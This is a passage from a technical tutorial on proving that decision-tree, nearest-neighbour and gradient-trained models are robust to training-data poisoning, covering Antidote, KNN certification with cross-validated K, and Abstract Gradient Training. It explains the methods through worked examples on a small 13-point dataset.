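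- A predicate divides every dataset if both sides have more than n points in T, so that no permitted removal can empty either side.
- It divides at least one dataset if both sides have at least one point in T.

A test of the form x ≤ c can divide the 13 points in 12 ways. With n = 2, eight of these tests divide every reduced dataset. The other four, x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1, x ≤ 12 and x ≤ 13, do not, because each has a side with only one or two points, which can all be removed.

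The tool sets the threshold using only the predicates that divide every dataset, since the learner can use these whichever points are missing. It then compares the threshold with the lower ends of all 12 predicates, because the learner might choose x ≤ 0 on a dataset that still contains the point at 0.

If no predicate divides every dataset, the tool has no safe threshold. It then returns every predicate that divides at least one dataset, along with a marker, ◇, for the possibility that the learner finds no usable predicate and stops. This always happens when there are fewer than 2n + 2 points before removal, because the two sides cannot both have more than n. In the 13-point example, it happens from n = 6 onwards. At n = 6 the marker is unnecessary, because at least seven points with different feature values are left after removal and some predicate always divides them, but the tool doesn't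 check for this. The data shrinks as the learner moves down a tree, while the budget usually doesn't, so this case is more likely at deeper levels.

The 2023 version by Drews and colleagues leaves out this distinction for simplicity. Meyer and colleagues avoid it by defining a learner that may choose any predicate on its list, whether or not the predicate divides the data. All these definitions assume a finite list of predicates, but Drews extends them to real-valued thresholds.

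### Filtering by several possible predicates

The previous step produces a set of predicates, usually written Ψ. For each predicate, the tool keeps the side of the data on which the input falls. It then joins all the resulting pairs into one. If the input satisfies some predicates and fails others, the join combines data from both kinds of branch.

Suppose n = 2, Ψ contains x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11, and the input is 5, which satisfies both. Filtering gives the nine points up to 10 and the ten points up to 11, each with a budget of 2, and their join is the ten points with a budget of 3. The join covers every dataset that could survive, whichever of the two predicates the learner chose. The lower bound on the white probability is 5/7 for x ≤ 10 and 5/8 for x ≤ 11, but it falls to 4/7 after the join. That value comes from a dataset with four white and three black points, which neither predicate could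 produce with two removals.

Surplus datasets can come from having several predicates in Ψ, as well as from the join. Different predicates may score best on different datasets that the pair describes, but the tool applies every predicate in Ψ to all of them. In general, no pair could describe exactly the datasets on which a particular predicate scores best. Keeping the results for different predicates separate avoids the join but requires storing more pairs.

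### Stopping when all the points agree

The learner stops early if all the remaining points have the same label. Some datasets in the set may meet this condition while others don't, so the tool follows both branches.

To describe the datasets that contain only class i, let Tᵢ be the points of T with that label. Reaching such a dataset requires removing all |T| − |Tᵢ| points of other classes. If this is more than n, it is impossible and the result is ⊥. Otherwise the result is

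⟨Tᵢ, n − (|T| − |Tᵢ|)⟩,

in which the budget is whatever remains after those removals. For the nine points up to 10, with n = 2, removing both black points uses up the budget and leaves the pair of seven white points and budget 0. Reaching an all-black dataset would take seven removals, so that case gives ⊥. The join of the two cases should be the seven white points with budget 0. If ⟨∅, 0⟩ stood in for ⊥, the formula would raise the budget to 7, which would allow all the white points to disappear as well.

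For the branch in which the labels still differ, Drews and colleagues pass on the original pair unchanged. This pair still includes the all-white dataset, which doesn't belong in the branch, but no tighter pair exists in this example. The full set of nine points has both labels, so the union must contain all nine. Some datasets with seven points also have both labels, so the smallest size must still be 7. The loss of precision therefore comes from the representation, not from the transformer.

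A branch can also stop because no predicate divides the data. If Ψ contains the marker ◇, one branch stops with the current pair, and the other continues with ◇ removed from Ψ. At the end, the tool joins the pair from the branch that ran to full depth with the pairs from all the branches that stopped early.

These joins sometimes lose no precision. Suppose the second pass for the input 5 keeps only the predicate x ≤ 0. The input does not satisfy it, so the continuing branch has the eight points from 1 to 10 with a budget of 2. The stopped branch has seven white points with a budget of 0. All seven are among those eight points, and the continuing branch already allows datasets as small as six, so the join equals the continuing branch's pair.

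### The soundness theorem and the final test

The complete abstract learner starts with ⟨T, n⟩ and the set {◇}, since it has not yet chosen a predicate. It then repeats the ordinary learner's steps up to the fixed maximum depth. It needs no record of earlier predicates, because the final label depends only on the points that remain.

Drews states the guarantee as follows. Let T′ be any dataset in Δn(T), and let R be the points that survive when the ordinary learner runs on T′ with the input x. If the abstract learner runs on ⟨T, n⟩ with the same input and ends with the pair ⟨F, m⟩, then

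R ∈ Δm(F).

The proof follows the learner step by step. At the start, T′ is in the concretisation of ⟨T, n⟩. If the current dataset is in the concretisation of the current pair, the set Ψ contains whichever predicate the learner chooses, and the filtered pair covers the dataset that remains. At each stopping test, the tool follows every branch the learner could take, and the final join covers them all. The depth is fixed, so the proof has finitely many steps.

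Antidote then computes an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ] for the probability of each class in ⟨F, m⟩. Class i dominates if its lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound:

lᵢ > uⱼ for every j ≠ i.

If some class dominates, it has the largest share in every dataset that could remain after the removal, so the learner predicts that class whichever points are removed, and the input is n-poisoning robust. The inequality has to be strict because the learner may break a tie in favour of either class.

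In the example with Ψ containing x ≤ 10 and x ≤ 11, the final pair has seven white points, three black points and a budget of 3. The white probability lies in [4/7, 1] and the black probability in [0, 3/7]. The join has brought the bounds closer together, but 4/7 is still greater than 3/7, so these two possible splits lead to a certified label of white.

With the tighter probabilities, the final test loses no further precision. Both lᵢ and uⱼ have the denominator |F| − m, so the test only has to check whether cᵢ − m > cⱼ, where the counts now refer to F. Class i must therefore lead every other class by more than m points. If it doesn't, removing m points of class i, or all of them if there are fewer, gives a dataset in Δm(F) with a tie or another winner.

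The plain probabilities can fail this test even when no allowed removal changes the prediction. For example, among the nine points up to 10, white leads by five, so a budget of 4 removals can't end its majority. The tighter form gives white at least 3/5 and black at most 2/5, which certifies white. The plain form gives white a lower bound of 3/9, which is below black's upper bound of 2/5, so the result is "unknown".

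Even with the tighter form, a failed test doesn't prove that removing up to n training points can change the prediction. The dataset that could change the label is in Δm(F), but it may be there only because F and m were enlarged by joins or by predicates that the learner would not choose on any reduced training set.

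## Keeping alternative splits separate

When the learner might choose either of two predicates, Antidote filters the data by each one and merges the results into a single dataset-budget pair. If the input satisfies one predicate but not the other, the filtered datasets have little in common, and the merged pair covers many datasets that neither predicate could produce. Drews and colleagues therefore built a second version of the analysis that stores the results in a list instead of merging them.

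### From 12 datasets to 382

Their example starts from the nine points with x ≤ 10, a budget of 1 and the input 4. Suppose the best predicate could be either x ≤ 3 or x ≤ 4. The input fails x ≤ 3, which leaves the points at 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10, but satisfies x ≤ 4, which leaves the points at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each set has five points and a budget of 1, and the two sets share only the point at 4.

The join takes the union of the two sets, which is all nine points. Either set may lose one of its five points, so the join must also allow for datasets of four points, which makes the budget 9 − 4 = 5. Before the split, Antidote had the same nine points with a budget of 1.

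A set of five points with a budget of 1 stands for six datasets, the full set and the five that lack one point. The two sets together stand for 12. The merged pair stands for

1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 + 126 = 382

datasets, of which 370 could not result from either predicate.

The damage is greatest if the learner makes another pass. Antidote can rule out a test only if at least one test has more points on each side than the budget. With nine points and a budget of 5, no test does, so Antidote has to keep all eight tests that divide the points. Each five-point set has a budget of only 1, so two tests still divide every possible dataset. For the points from 0 to 4, these are x ≤ 1 and x ≤ 2.

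If the learner stops after this split, whether merging changes the verdict depends on the colours of the points. With the original colours, it doesn't. The points from 0 to 4 include three white and two black, so one removal can produce a tie, and the result is "unknown" with or without the merge. Merging does change the verdict if the points at 4 and 10 swap colours, so that the black points are at 0 and 10. Each five-point set then has four white points and one black, and white wins in both whichever point is removed. The merged pair has seven white points, two black points and a budget of 5, which allows a tie of two against two. That tie needs both black points, but no dataset produced by either split contains both.

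### A list of dataset-budget pairs

In the more precise version, the abstract element is a set of entries. Each entry holds a pair ⟨Tᵢ, nᵢ⟩ and its own set Ψᵢ of predicates that the learner may have chosen. The datasets it stands for are those of all the pairs together. This is a disjunctive domain, because the real dataset belongs to one entry or another. To join two such elements, Antidote puts their entries into one set:

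D₁ ⊔ D₂ = D₁ ∪ D₂.

No budget rises and no new dataset appears. The empty set of entries represents "no dataset", since adding it to another set changes nothing.

The rest of the analysis runs as before on each entry. Filtering by three possible predicates turns one entry into three. The test for data of a single class produces a separate entry for each class that could be the only one left. At the end, Antidote can certify the prediction if the same class dominates in every entry.

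With three or more classes, making this comparison within each entry can prove a result that combined intervals cannot. Suppose two entries each have a budget of 0. One has four points of class A, three of B and three of C, and the other has eleven of A and nine of B. A wins in both. But A's share ranges from 0.40 to 0.55 across them and B's from 0.30 to 0.45, so the combined intervals overlap and can't prove that A wins.

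Drews points out that the list is at least as precise as the merged pair by construction. With a fixed set of predicates, this is because every entry represents a subset of the datasets that the merged pair represents. Given fewer datasets, each step computes intervals that are no wider and keeps no additional predicates, so a proof that succeeds on the merged pair would also succeed on every entry. The guarantee covers only precision, and in a few of Drews's experiments the list ran out of time on inputs that the merged version certified.

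The list does not remove all the imprecision. Antidote still applies each predicate to every dataset in an entry, including those on which the learner would choose a different one. Drews and colleagues picked x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4 for illustration, without checking that the learner could choose them. With the original colours and at most one removal, the nine points give ten datasets. The learner picks x ≤ 0 on nine of them, x ≤ 4 on the one that lacks the point at 0, and x ≤ 3 on none.

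Suppose Antidote could identify x ≤ 0 and x ≤ 4 as the only candidate splits. For the input 4, the entry for x ≤ 4 would still hold the points from 0 to 4 with a budget of 1, which allows a tie between, say, the white points at 1 and 2 and the black points at 0 and 4. But the learner chooses x ≤ 4 only when the point at 0 is missing, which leaves three white points and one black. The prediction is therefore robust after this split, but the list can't establish this because the entry still includes datasets that contain the point at 0.

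A long enough list of pairs could describe any collection of datasets exactly, because a pair with a budget of 0 stands for a single dataset and the list could have one entry per dataset. The tool would then be back to trying every dataset in turn.

### How the number of cases grows

If Antidote keeps r predicates for every entry, one pass turns each entry into r entries, and d passes turn the first one into rᵈ. Ten predicates per entry and four passes give 10,000 entries. Branches that stop early add more. With two classes, an entry can produce up to three of these on each pass: all white, all black, and no usable predicate. Over four passes that makes at most

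3 × (1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000) = 3,333

further entries. The merged version, by contrast, carries a single pair from one pass to the next.

The number r tends to rise with the budget, because a larger budget widens the score intervals, and with depth, because the budget grows relative to the remaining data. Drews found that the running time of the list version grew exponentially with depth.

Some entries are duplicates. For the input 5, filtering by x ≤ 10 and then by x ≤ 0 leaves the eight points from 1 to 10 with the original budget, and so does filtering in the opposite order. Four different predicates can be applied in 24 orders that all lead to the same pair, and a tool needs to keep only one copy of it. Removing duplicates reduces the number of entries, but it still grows with the number of predicates.

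### Merging only similar cases

Drews proposed a middle course as future work: merge entries that resemble each other and keep the rest apart. The example with x ≤ 3 and x ≤ 4 suggests what "resemble" should mean. The two predicates are as close as they can be, since they disagree about only one training point. Whether merging them is expensive depends on the input:

| Input | Points left by x ≤ 3 | Points left by x ≤ 4 | Datasets if separate | Merged pair | Datasets if merged |
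|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 12 | nine points, budget 5 | 382 |
| 5 | 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10 | five points, budget 2 | 16 |

The input 5 fails both predicates, so one surviving set contains the other and merging adds only six datasets. The input 4 lies between the thresholds, so it satisfies one predicate and fails the other. A rule for partial merging should therefore be based on which training points survive, not on how similar the predicates are. For two thresholds on the same feature with the input on the same side of both, the merged budget rises by at most the number of training points between them. A tool could merge the pairs with the smallest increase first, until the list is short enough to handle.

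Any such rule would be sound, because every join covers both of the pairs it replaces. Its trade-off between speed and precision would have to be measured, as Drews's experiments compare only merging everything with merging nothing.

### Thresholds that change with the data

So far the learner has chosen from a fixed list of predicates, but practical decision-tree learners usually compute their thresholds from the training data. In the version that Drews analyses, the learner sorts the values of a feature and places a threshold halfway between each pair of neighbouring values. The 13-point example has 12 of these thresholds: 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 5.5 and so on up to 13.5.

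Removing a point changes the list. Without the point at 4, the values 3 and 7 become neighbours and the learner considers x ≤ 5, which it would not do on the full data. If all the values differ, the number of pairs that can become neighbours after up to n removals is

(|T| − 1) + (|T| − 2) + … + (|T| − 1 − n),

or roughly (n + 1)|T| when n is small compared with |T|. In the example this gives 23 pairs for n = 1 and 33 for n = 2. The count applies to each feature separately, and the list version could create an entry for every threshold that might be best.

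Drews avoids this by grouping the thresholds. For each pair of neighbouring values a and b in the current dataset, Antidote uses one symbolic predicate, x ≤ [a, b), which stands for every test x ≤ τ with a ≤ τ < b. Any new threshold falls into one of these groups, as 5 does into [4, 7). The example therefore needs only 12 symbolic predicates, whatever the budget.

A symbolic predicate has three possible answers for a value x:

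- true, if x ≤ a, because x passes every test in the group;
- false, if x ≥ b, because x fails every test;
- maybe, if a < x < b, because the answer depends on τ.

To filter a dataset-budget pair by a group of thresholds [a, b), Antidote applies the two end cases, x ≤ a and x < b, separately and joins the results. Suppose it used the wide group [3, 8) on the nine points up to 10, with a budget of 1. The test x ≤ 3 keeps four points and x < 8 keeps six, so the join has six points and a budget of 3. The budget grows by 2 to cover the points at 4 and 7, which some thresholds in the group keep and others discard.

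This loss disappears when a and b are neighbouring values, because no training point lies strictly between them. Both end cases then keep the same points, so the join changes nothing. This depends on the strict inequality in x < b. If the upper case were x ≤ b, the points with value b would enter the merged set, and the budget would rise by their number.

### An input that falls in a gap

The answer "maybe" does arise for the input, because its value may differ from every training point's. For instance, the tests x ≤ 4 and x ≤ 5 divide the 13 training points identically, but the input 5 fails the first and passes the second.

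Antidote follows both sides for such an input. For example, with the full 13 points, the input 5 and the symbolic predicate x ≤ [4, 7), thresholds from 4 up to but not including 5 send the input right, and those from 5 up send it left. With one removal, the only thresholds that can occur in this interval are 5, 5.5 and 6, which all send the input left. Antidote still has to keep the right side, because the symbolic predicate doesn't record which thresholds in the interval can occur. With two removals, the input can go right. If the points at 3 and 4 are both missing, the threshold is 4.5, halfway between the neighbours 2 and 7.

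Merging is especially imprecise when the input lies inside a symbolic predicate's interval, because the input could then fall on either side of the split. If Antidote kept x ≤ [4, 7) with a budget of 1, the left side would have five points and the right side eight. Their join would be all 13 points with a budget of 9, whereas the list version stores the two sides as separate entries. At most one symbolic predicate per feature can have this effect, because the gaps between neighbouring values don't overlap and the input can lie in only one.

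### Choosing the best split among groups

Grouping could in principle make the choice of predicates unsound. Antidote discards a predicate when another is certain to score better on every dataset. But a group contains thresholds that the learner would never compute, and if one of them scored unrealistically well, Antidote could discard a predicate that the learner might choose.

Drews proves that this can't happen. Let T′ be any reduced dataset, and take any group [a, b) that has points of T′ on both sides. The learner trained on T′ considers the midpoint between the largest remaining value that is at most a and the smallest that is at least b. That midpoint may lie outside [a, b), but it splits T′ into the same two sets as every threshold in the group. The score depends only on those sets, so every threshold in the group scores the same as that midpoint.

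The earlier argument for a fixed list then applies here too. The group that Antidote compares the others with scores the same as one of the tests the learner considered, so the learner's choice on T′ scores at least as well as that group. Antidote therefore keeps the group that contains the learner's choice.

Numerical features still take more computation than yes-or-no features because each has many possible thresholds. In the images of ones and sevens that Drews uses, each pixel has one of 256 grey levels and so at most 255 symbolic predicates. The 784 pixels can therefore have up to 199,920 in total. In a black-and-white version of the same images, each pixel needs only one test, for a total of 784.

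## Representing the set by label counts

A decision tree tests each remaining point against the next predicate, so Antidote has to store the training points themselves. A K-nearest-neighbour learner takes a vote among the K points closest to the input, so its prediction depends only on how many of them have each label. Li and colleagues therefore describe a set of removed points by its label count, the number of points it contains from each class.

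Let R = T \ T′ be the removal set, the points missing from a reduced dataset T′, and let c(R) be its label count. For a collection C of removal sets and a set S of label counts, the abstraction and the concretisation are

α(C) = {c(R) : R ∈ C} and γ(S) = {R ⊆ T : c(R) ∈ S}.

These form a Galois connection, since α(C) is contained in S exactly when C is contained in γ(S).

Suppose the neighbourhood of an input contains three points, p and q with label a, and r with label b. There are six ways to remove one or two of them, but only four label counts:

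| Label count | Removal sets |
|---|---|
| one a | {p}, {q} |
| one b | {r} |
| two a | {p, q} |
| one a, one b | {p, r}, {q, r} |

The reduction grows quickly with the number of points. For 13 points in two classes, there are 8,100 ways to remove up to ten points, but at most 66 distinct label counts.

If K is fixed, the label count retains all the information that affects the vote. Suppose i of the removed points were closer to the input than the farthest of the K points that now vote. The voters are the K + i nearest points of T without those i points, so their label count is that of the K + i points minus that of the i points. Since i is at most n, points beyond the K + n nearest do not affect the vote.

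### Direct and indirect influence

When the trainer chooses K by cross-validation, which predicts each group of training points from the others, removing a point can change the prediction in two ways. It can change which points are the K nearest, which Li and colleagues call direct influence, or it can change K itself, which they call indirect influence.

The 13-point example shows how strong indirect influence can be. Suppose the trainer chooses between K = 1 and K = 3 by predicting each point from the other twelve. K = 3 misclassifies the points at 0, 4 and 11. K = 1 misclassifies those and the point at 1, so the trainer chooses K = 3. The input 5 then gets the label white, because its three nearest neighbours are the white points at 3 and 7 and the black point at 4.

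Removing the white point at 1 leaves the three voters for the input 5 unchanged. But the white points at 2 and 3 each lose a white neighbour, and the black points at 0 and 4 now outvote the remaining white one. K = 3 therefore misclassifies five of the 12 remaining points, while K = 1 misclassifies only three. The trainer switches to K = 1, and the input 5 takes the black label of the point at 4. If K were fixed at 3, removing any four points would not change this prediction, but when K is tuned, a single removal changes it.

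The label count of the removed points does not determine this. Removing the white point at 9 gives the same label count as removing the white point at 1, but removing the one at 9 leaves K at 3 and the input 5 white.

### The quick check

Tuning is also the slow part of the learner. Li and colleagues report that choosing K for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, may take 30 minutes, while a single prediction may take less than one. Their 2023 method starts with a quick check that avoids tuning altogether by treating every candidate K as possible. For each candidate, it performs these steps:

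1. Find the most common label, y, among the K nearest points.
2. Take the K + n nearest points and remove n that have label y.
3. If y is no longer the most common label among the K points left, stop with the result "unknown".
4. If y differs from the label that another candidate K gave, stop with the result "unknown".

If every candidate passes, the prediction is certified. The printed algorithm takes y from the K + n nearest points in step 1, but the paper's text and examples use the K nearest. Except when there are ties, both versions give the same result, because a label that passes step 2 must also be the most common label among the K nearest.

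For K = 3 and n = 2, two inputs from the 13-point example give opposite results:

| Input | Three nearest | Five nearest | After removing two points with the winning label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 black | 4 black, 1 white | 2 black, 1 white |
| 0 | 2 white, 1 black | 3 white, 2 black | 1 white, 2 black |

For the input 12, black keeps its majority at K = 3. If K = 1 is the only other candidate, the check then takes the three nearest points, which are all black, and removes two. One black point is left, so both values of K give black and the prediction is certified. For the input 0, white loses its majority at K = 3, so the check stops.

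With K fixed and ties aside, steps 2 and 3 are exact. Let cⱼ be the number of points with label j among the K + n nearest. Label y passes when

cᵧ − n > cⱼ for every other label j.

If this holds, no permitted removal can leave fewer than cᵧ − n votes for y or more than cⱼ votes for j, so y always wins. If it fails, removing n points with label y gives a dataset in Δn(T) on which y loses or ties. When fewer than n points have that label, removing all of them has the same effect. For the input 0, removing the points at 1 and 2 gives one such dataset, and the vote among the points at 0, 3 and 4 is then black.

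The quick check loses precision because it allows every K. Suppose K = 11 is also a candidate in the 13-point example. The 11 points nearest to the input 12 include six white and five black, so K = 11 gives white and the quick check returns "unknown", even at n = 1. But no single removal could make the trainer choose K = 11. If a white point is missing, K = 11 misclassifies all 12 remaining points. If a black point is missing, K = 11 misclassifies five, while K = 3 misclassifies at most three. The prediction for the input 12 is therefore robust at n = 1.

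Small values of K make certification difficult for a different reason. If K = 1 is a candidate, the n + 1 nearest points must all have the same label, because removing up to n points can make any of them the nearest. In their experiments, Li and colleagues let K range from 1 to a tenth of the training set. To certify a digit at n = 180, the quick check therefore requires the 181 nearest images to share a label and every K up to 6,000 to give that label.

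### Narrowing the possible values of K

An earlier method, from *Proving Robustness of KNN Against Adversarial Data Poisoning* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2022), uses cross-validation to exclude some values of K before it checks the prediction. Running cross-validation on every reduced dataset would take too long, so the method bounds the error of each K by examining the training points one at a time.

For each training point, the method looks at its K + n nearest neighbours in the other groups. If the learner classifies the point correctly, the method removes neighbours with the correct label to see whether the prediction could become wrong. If the learner misclassifies the point, it removes neighbours with other labels to see whether the prediction could become right. In the 13-point example with K = 3 and n = 2, three of the points turn out as follows:

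| Training point | Label | Five nearest other points | Possible predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | black | 4 white, 1 black | always wrong |
| 7 | white | 4 white, 1 black | always right |
| 11 | black | 3 white, 2 black | right or wrong |

Points that are always misclassified count towards the lower bound on the error, and the upper bound also includes points that may be misclassified. A sound bound must also allow for the tested point being removed, in which case it no longer counts towards the error.

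The method then keeps each K whose lower bound is no greater than the smallest upper bound, the same rule Antidote uses for predicates. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2023) applies this rule to wrong labels instead of removed points. In its example, four values of K have error ranges of [0.1, 0.2], [0.1, 0.3], [0.3, 0.4] and [0.3, 0.5]. The smallest upper bound is 0.2, so only the first two values of K remain.

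Finally, the 2022 method checks that the input keeps the same label for every remaining K. It can certify predictions that the quick check cannot, but its error bounds are loose because it considers up to n removals separately for each training point. Such bounds would not exclude K = 11 from the earlier example at n = 1. K = 11 misclassifies all six black points whichever other point is missing, and the upper bound for K = 1 is also six. That upper bound counts errors at both 3 and 10, although one removal cannot cause both. K = 1 misclassifies the point at 3 only if the point at 2 is missing, and the point at 10 only if the point at 9 is missing.

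### Searching for a real counterexample

The 2022 method can return "certified" or "unknown", but it cannot show that a prediction is not robust. The 2023 method adds a search for an actual dataset that changes the label. When the quick check fails, it runs the ordinary learner on T to find the prediction y, then looks for removal sets that could change y.

For each candidate K, binary search finds m, the smallest number of the K + n nearest points that must be removed to change the label. If m exceeds n, no permitted removal can change the label for that K. Otherwise, the method lists all removal sets that include at least m of these K + n points, with any remaining removals taken from elsewhere in T.

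This can greatly reduce the search. With 1,000 training points, n = 2 and K = 3 as the only candidate, there are 500,500 ways to remove one or two points. If m = 2, both removed points must be among the five nearest, which leaves ten possibilities. If m = 1, there are 4,990, because the second point can be anywhere in the training set.

The method then goes through the list. For each removal set, it chooses K again by cross-validation and predicts the input's label. If the label differs from y, that removal set falsifies the prediction. If the method reaches the end of the list without finding a different label, it certifies the prediction, since it has tried or ruled out every removal set. The result is "unknown" only if the method reaches the time limit first, which was 1,800 seconds per input in the experiments.

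If some candidate K gives a different label before any removal, m is 0 and the list includes every removal set. Li and colleagues did not encounter this case in their experiments, but it occurs twice in the 13-point example at n = 1. For the input 5, the candidate K = 1 already gives black, so the method has to try every one-point removal, and it finds that removing the point at 1 changes the label. For the input 12, the candidate K = 11 gives white. The method tries all 13 removals, finds none that leads to K = 11, and certifies black.

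Repeating cross-validation for each removal set would still be slow, so the method stores which training points each K misclassified on the full data. After a removal, it deletes the missing points from these lists and rechecks a remaining point only if two conditions hold:

- At least one of the missing points was among its nearest neighbours, up to the largest candidate K.
- The quick check could not certify its prediction.

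All other points keep their earlier results. This shortcut also keeps each point in its original cross-validation group. A learner that divided the reduced dataset into new random groups might choose a different K, so the search results apply to a learner that keeps the groups fixed. Certificates from the quick check hold for any grouping because they cover every candidate K.

### A certificate for fixed K

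Jia, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, start from a clean training set and a fixed K, and allow an attacker to modify, add or remove points. The poisoning size e is the smallest number of such changes that turns the clean set into the poisoned one. Each change can corrupt at most one vote, and in the worst case it moves that vote from the winning label a to the runner-up b. If a has s_a votes and b has s_b, the prediction stays the same as long as

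e ≤ ⌈(s_a − s_b + t)/2⌉ − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and t is 1 if a wins ties against b and 0 otherwise.

The theorem requires a fixed rule for breaking ties. Jia and colleagues settle tied votes by ranking the labels in advance. For training points at equal distances, they suggest ranking by a cryptographic hash of each point's features and label, so that poisoned points cannot change the order of the clean ones.

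For the input 12 with K = 3, all three votes are black and the formula gives e = 1. Relabelling the points at 11 and 13 as white would change the prediction to white, so no certificate that covers modifications could guarantee the prediction against 2 changes. If points can only be removed, the prediction stays black after any 2 removals, because the next points to join the vote include the black point at 14. Jia and colleagues' certificate covers more kinds of attack, but it is less precise for the removal family because it counts every lost vote as a vote for the runner-up.

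The theorem also applies to radius nearest neighbours, a learner in which every training point within a fixed distance r of the input votes. For this learner, Jia and colleagues can certify several inputs together if their predicted labels differ. Suppose two inputs have correct predictions, each with a lead of five votes and no advantage in ties, and the attacker may poison three points. The formula certifies each input only up to e = 2. Adding three votes for the runner-up reduces either lead to two, so the attacker must also remove two votes for the winner to change that prediction. Changing both predictions would take four removals, since no training point can vote for both winning labels. The attacker can remove at most three votes, so at least one prediction stays correct.

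Li and colleagues call this fixed-K certificate unsound because it leaves out the choice of K. The theorem is correct when K is chosen in advance, but it is misapplied when a trainer tunes K on data that may be poisoned and then treats it as fixed. A trainer who sets K beforehand, or tunes it on separate data known to be clean, avoids this error and needs to run the exact test from the quick check only for that K.

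## Bounding the trained model or encoding the set exactly

In a nearest-neighbour vote, every voter counts equally, and removing one doesn't change how the others vote. Models that learn by gradient descent, as neural networks do, have neither property. Such a model has numerical parameters, written θ. At each training step the trainer takes a batch of points and computes a gradient for each one, which is the rate at which the model's error on that point rises as each parameter increases. The trainer then moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

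new θ = θ − α × (average gradient),

where α is the learning rate.

If a model with one parameter θ predicts θx and has squared error (θx − y)², the gradient for a point is 2x(θx − y). At θ = 0, two points with label y = 1, one at x = 1 and the other at x = −3, have gradients of −2 and 6. Removing either point lowers the number of points with that label by one, but in a gradient descent step the first point moves θ up and the second moves it down three times as far.

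Removing a point also changes the gradients of all the remaining points in the second step, once its absence has changed θ in the first. A dataset-budget pair could still describe the possible training sets, but not the parameters each would produce.

### One training step on intervals

*Abstract Gradient Training* (AGT) abstracts the model instead of the data. It leaves the training set and the budget n unchanged and tracks an interval for each parameter through training. Together these intervals form a box, an abstract element whose concretisation is the set of all combinations of parameter values inside it. The box is sound if, for every permitted dataset, it contains the parameters that training would produce.

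Each training step has three stages:

1. For each point in the batch, AGT bounds the gradient over all parameter values in the current box. In a neural network, this means applying interval arithmetic forwards through the layers to the output, then backwards through the gradient calculation.
2. AGT bounds the average gradient, allowing for up to n missing points.
3. AGT subtracts α times this average from the parameter intervals.

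Suppose a batch has b points and the gradient of point i lies in [lᵢ, uᵢ]. If up to n points may be missing, the average gradient lies between

(sum of the b − n smallest lᵢ) / (b − n) and (sum of the b − n largest uᵢ) / (b − n).

Removing the n smallest gradients gives the upper bound, and removing the n largest gives the lower bound. The gradients have to be ranked by signed value, as in the paper's proof, although the paper's definition refers to "magnitude". Antidote's tighter class probabilities use the same calculation, with zeros and ones in place of gradients.

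For example, let four points all have x = 1 and the labels 1, 0, −1 and −2. At θ = 0 their gradients are −2, 0, 2 and 4, with an average of 1. With n = 1, the upper bound is (0 + 2 + 4)/3 = 2 and the lower bound is (−2 + 0 + 2)/3 = 0. If α = 0.1, the new parameter lies in

[0 − 0.1 × 2, 0 − 0.1 × 0] = [−0.2, 0].

The ends swap because a large gradient lowers θ. Both ends are exact at this point, since an actual removal produces each of them.

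### How the interval grows

In the second step each gradient is an interval, because θ may lie anywhere in [−0.2, 0]. The four gradients become [−2.4, −2], [−0.4, 0], [1.6, 2] and [3.6, 4], and their average after one removal lies in [−0.4, 2]. The new interval for θ is [−0.4, 0.04]. Training separately on each of the five possible datasets gives values of θ from −0.36 to 0.

| Step | AGT's interval for θ | True range |
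|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.20, 0] | [−0.20, 0] |
| 2 | [−0.40, 0.04] | [−0.36, 0] |
| 3 | [−0.61, 0.12] | [−0.49, 0] |
| 10 | [−3.04, 2.15] | [−0.89, 0] |

The true range never becomes wider than 1, whereas AGT's interval grows by more than a fifth at every step. The extra width comes from the dependency problem, since θ appears twice in the update θ − 0.2(θ − ȳ), where ȳ is the average remaining label. Rewriting the update as 0.8θ + 0.2ȳ would give the true range in this example, but the gradients of a neural network can seldom be simplified this way.

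A larger batch slows the growth. If each of the four points appeared 1,000 times and n were still 1, the interval after ten steps would be about 0.004 wide instead of 5.2. One missing point would hardly change the average, so later steps would have little initial uncertainty to magnify. *Abstract Gradient Training* reports that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data.

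With more than one parameter, AGT's bounds are also loose because it chooses the worst n removals separately for each parameter. Removing one point might give the highest value of the first parameter and removing another the highest value of the second, but the box also includes the corner where both are highest, which no single removal produces.

AGT also applies the budget to each batch independently. With 20 batches and n = 5, the analysis allows for up to 100 removed points. A guarantee about the whole dataset still covers only five removals, because all five could be in the same batch.

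The guarantee assumes the same starting parameters and the same order of training points. It also assumes that removing a point makes its batch smaller, because regrouping the remaining points into full batches could produce parameters outside the box. AGT therefore covers Δn(T) for a learner that keeps the remaining points in their original batches.

### Added and altered points

An attacker who can insert any point could produce an arbitrarily large gradient, so no finite interval would be sound. To prevent this, the trainer has to clip the gradients, replacing any component above a limit κ with κ and any below −κ with −κ. Clipping changes the learner, so the proof applies only to a model trained with it.

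If the attacker may replace up to n points, the upper bound on the average gradient is the sum of the b − n largest gradients and n gradients equal to κ, divided by b. The lower bound uses the b − n smallest gradients and n gradients equal to −κ. These bounds also hold if the attacker only removes points or only adds them, since both change the average less than replacement does.

A weaker attacker can only alter existing points, shifting each feature by at most ε and each label by at most ν. AGT bounds every gradient with and without the alteration, then raises the upper bound on the sum by the n largest increases and reduces the lower bound by the n largest decreases. Clipping is unnecessary because a small change to a point has a limited effect on its gradient.

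For the first step of the example, where the four gradients are −2, 0, 2 and 4, the bounds are:

| What may happen to one point | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| Its label shifts by up to 0.5 | [0.75, 1.25] |
| It disappears | [0, 2] |
| Any other point replaces it, with κ = 4 | [−1, 2.5] |

### From parameters to predictions

After training, AGT runs a new input through the model with the parameter intervals to get an interval for each class's score, then compares these intervals as Antidote does. The parameter intervals don't depend on the input, unlike Antidote's analysis, so AGT can reuse them for any number of predictions.

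Interval arithmetic takes about four times as much computation as ordinary arithmetic, but on graphics processors AGT typically less than doubles the training time.

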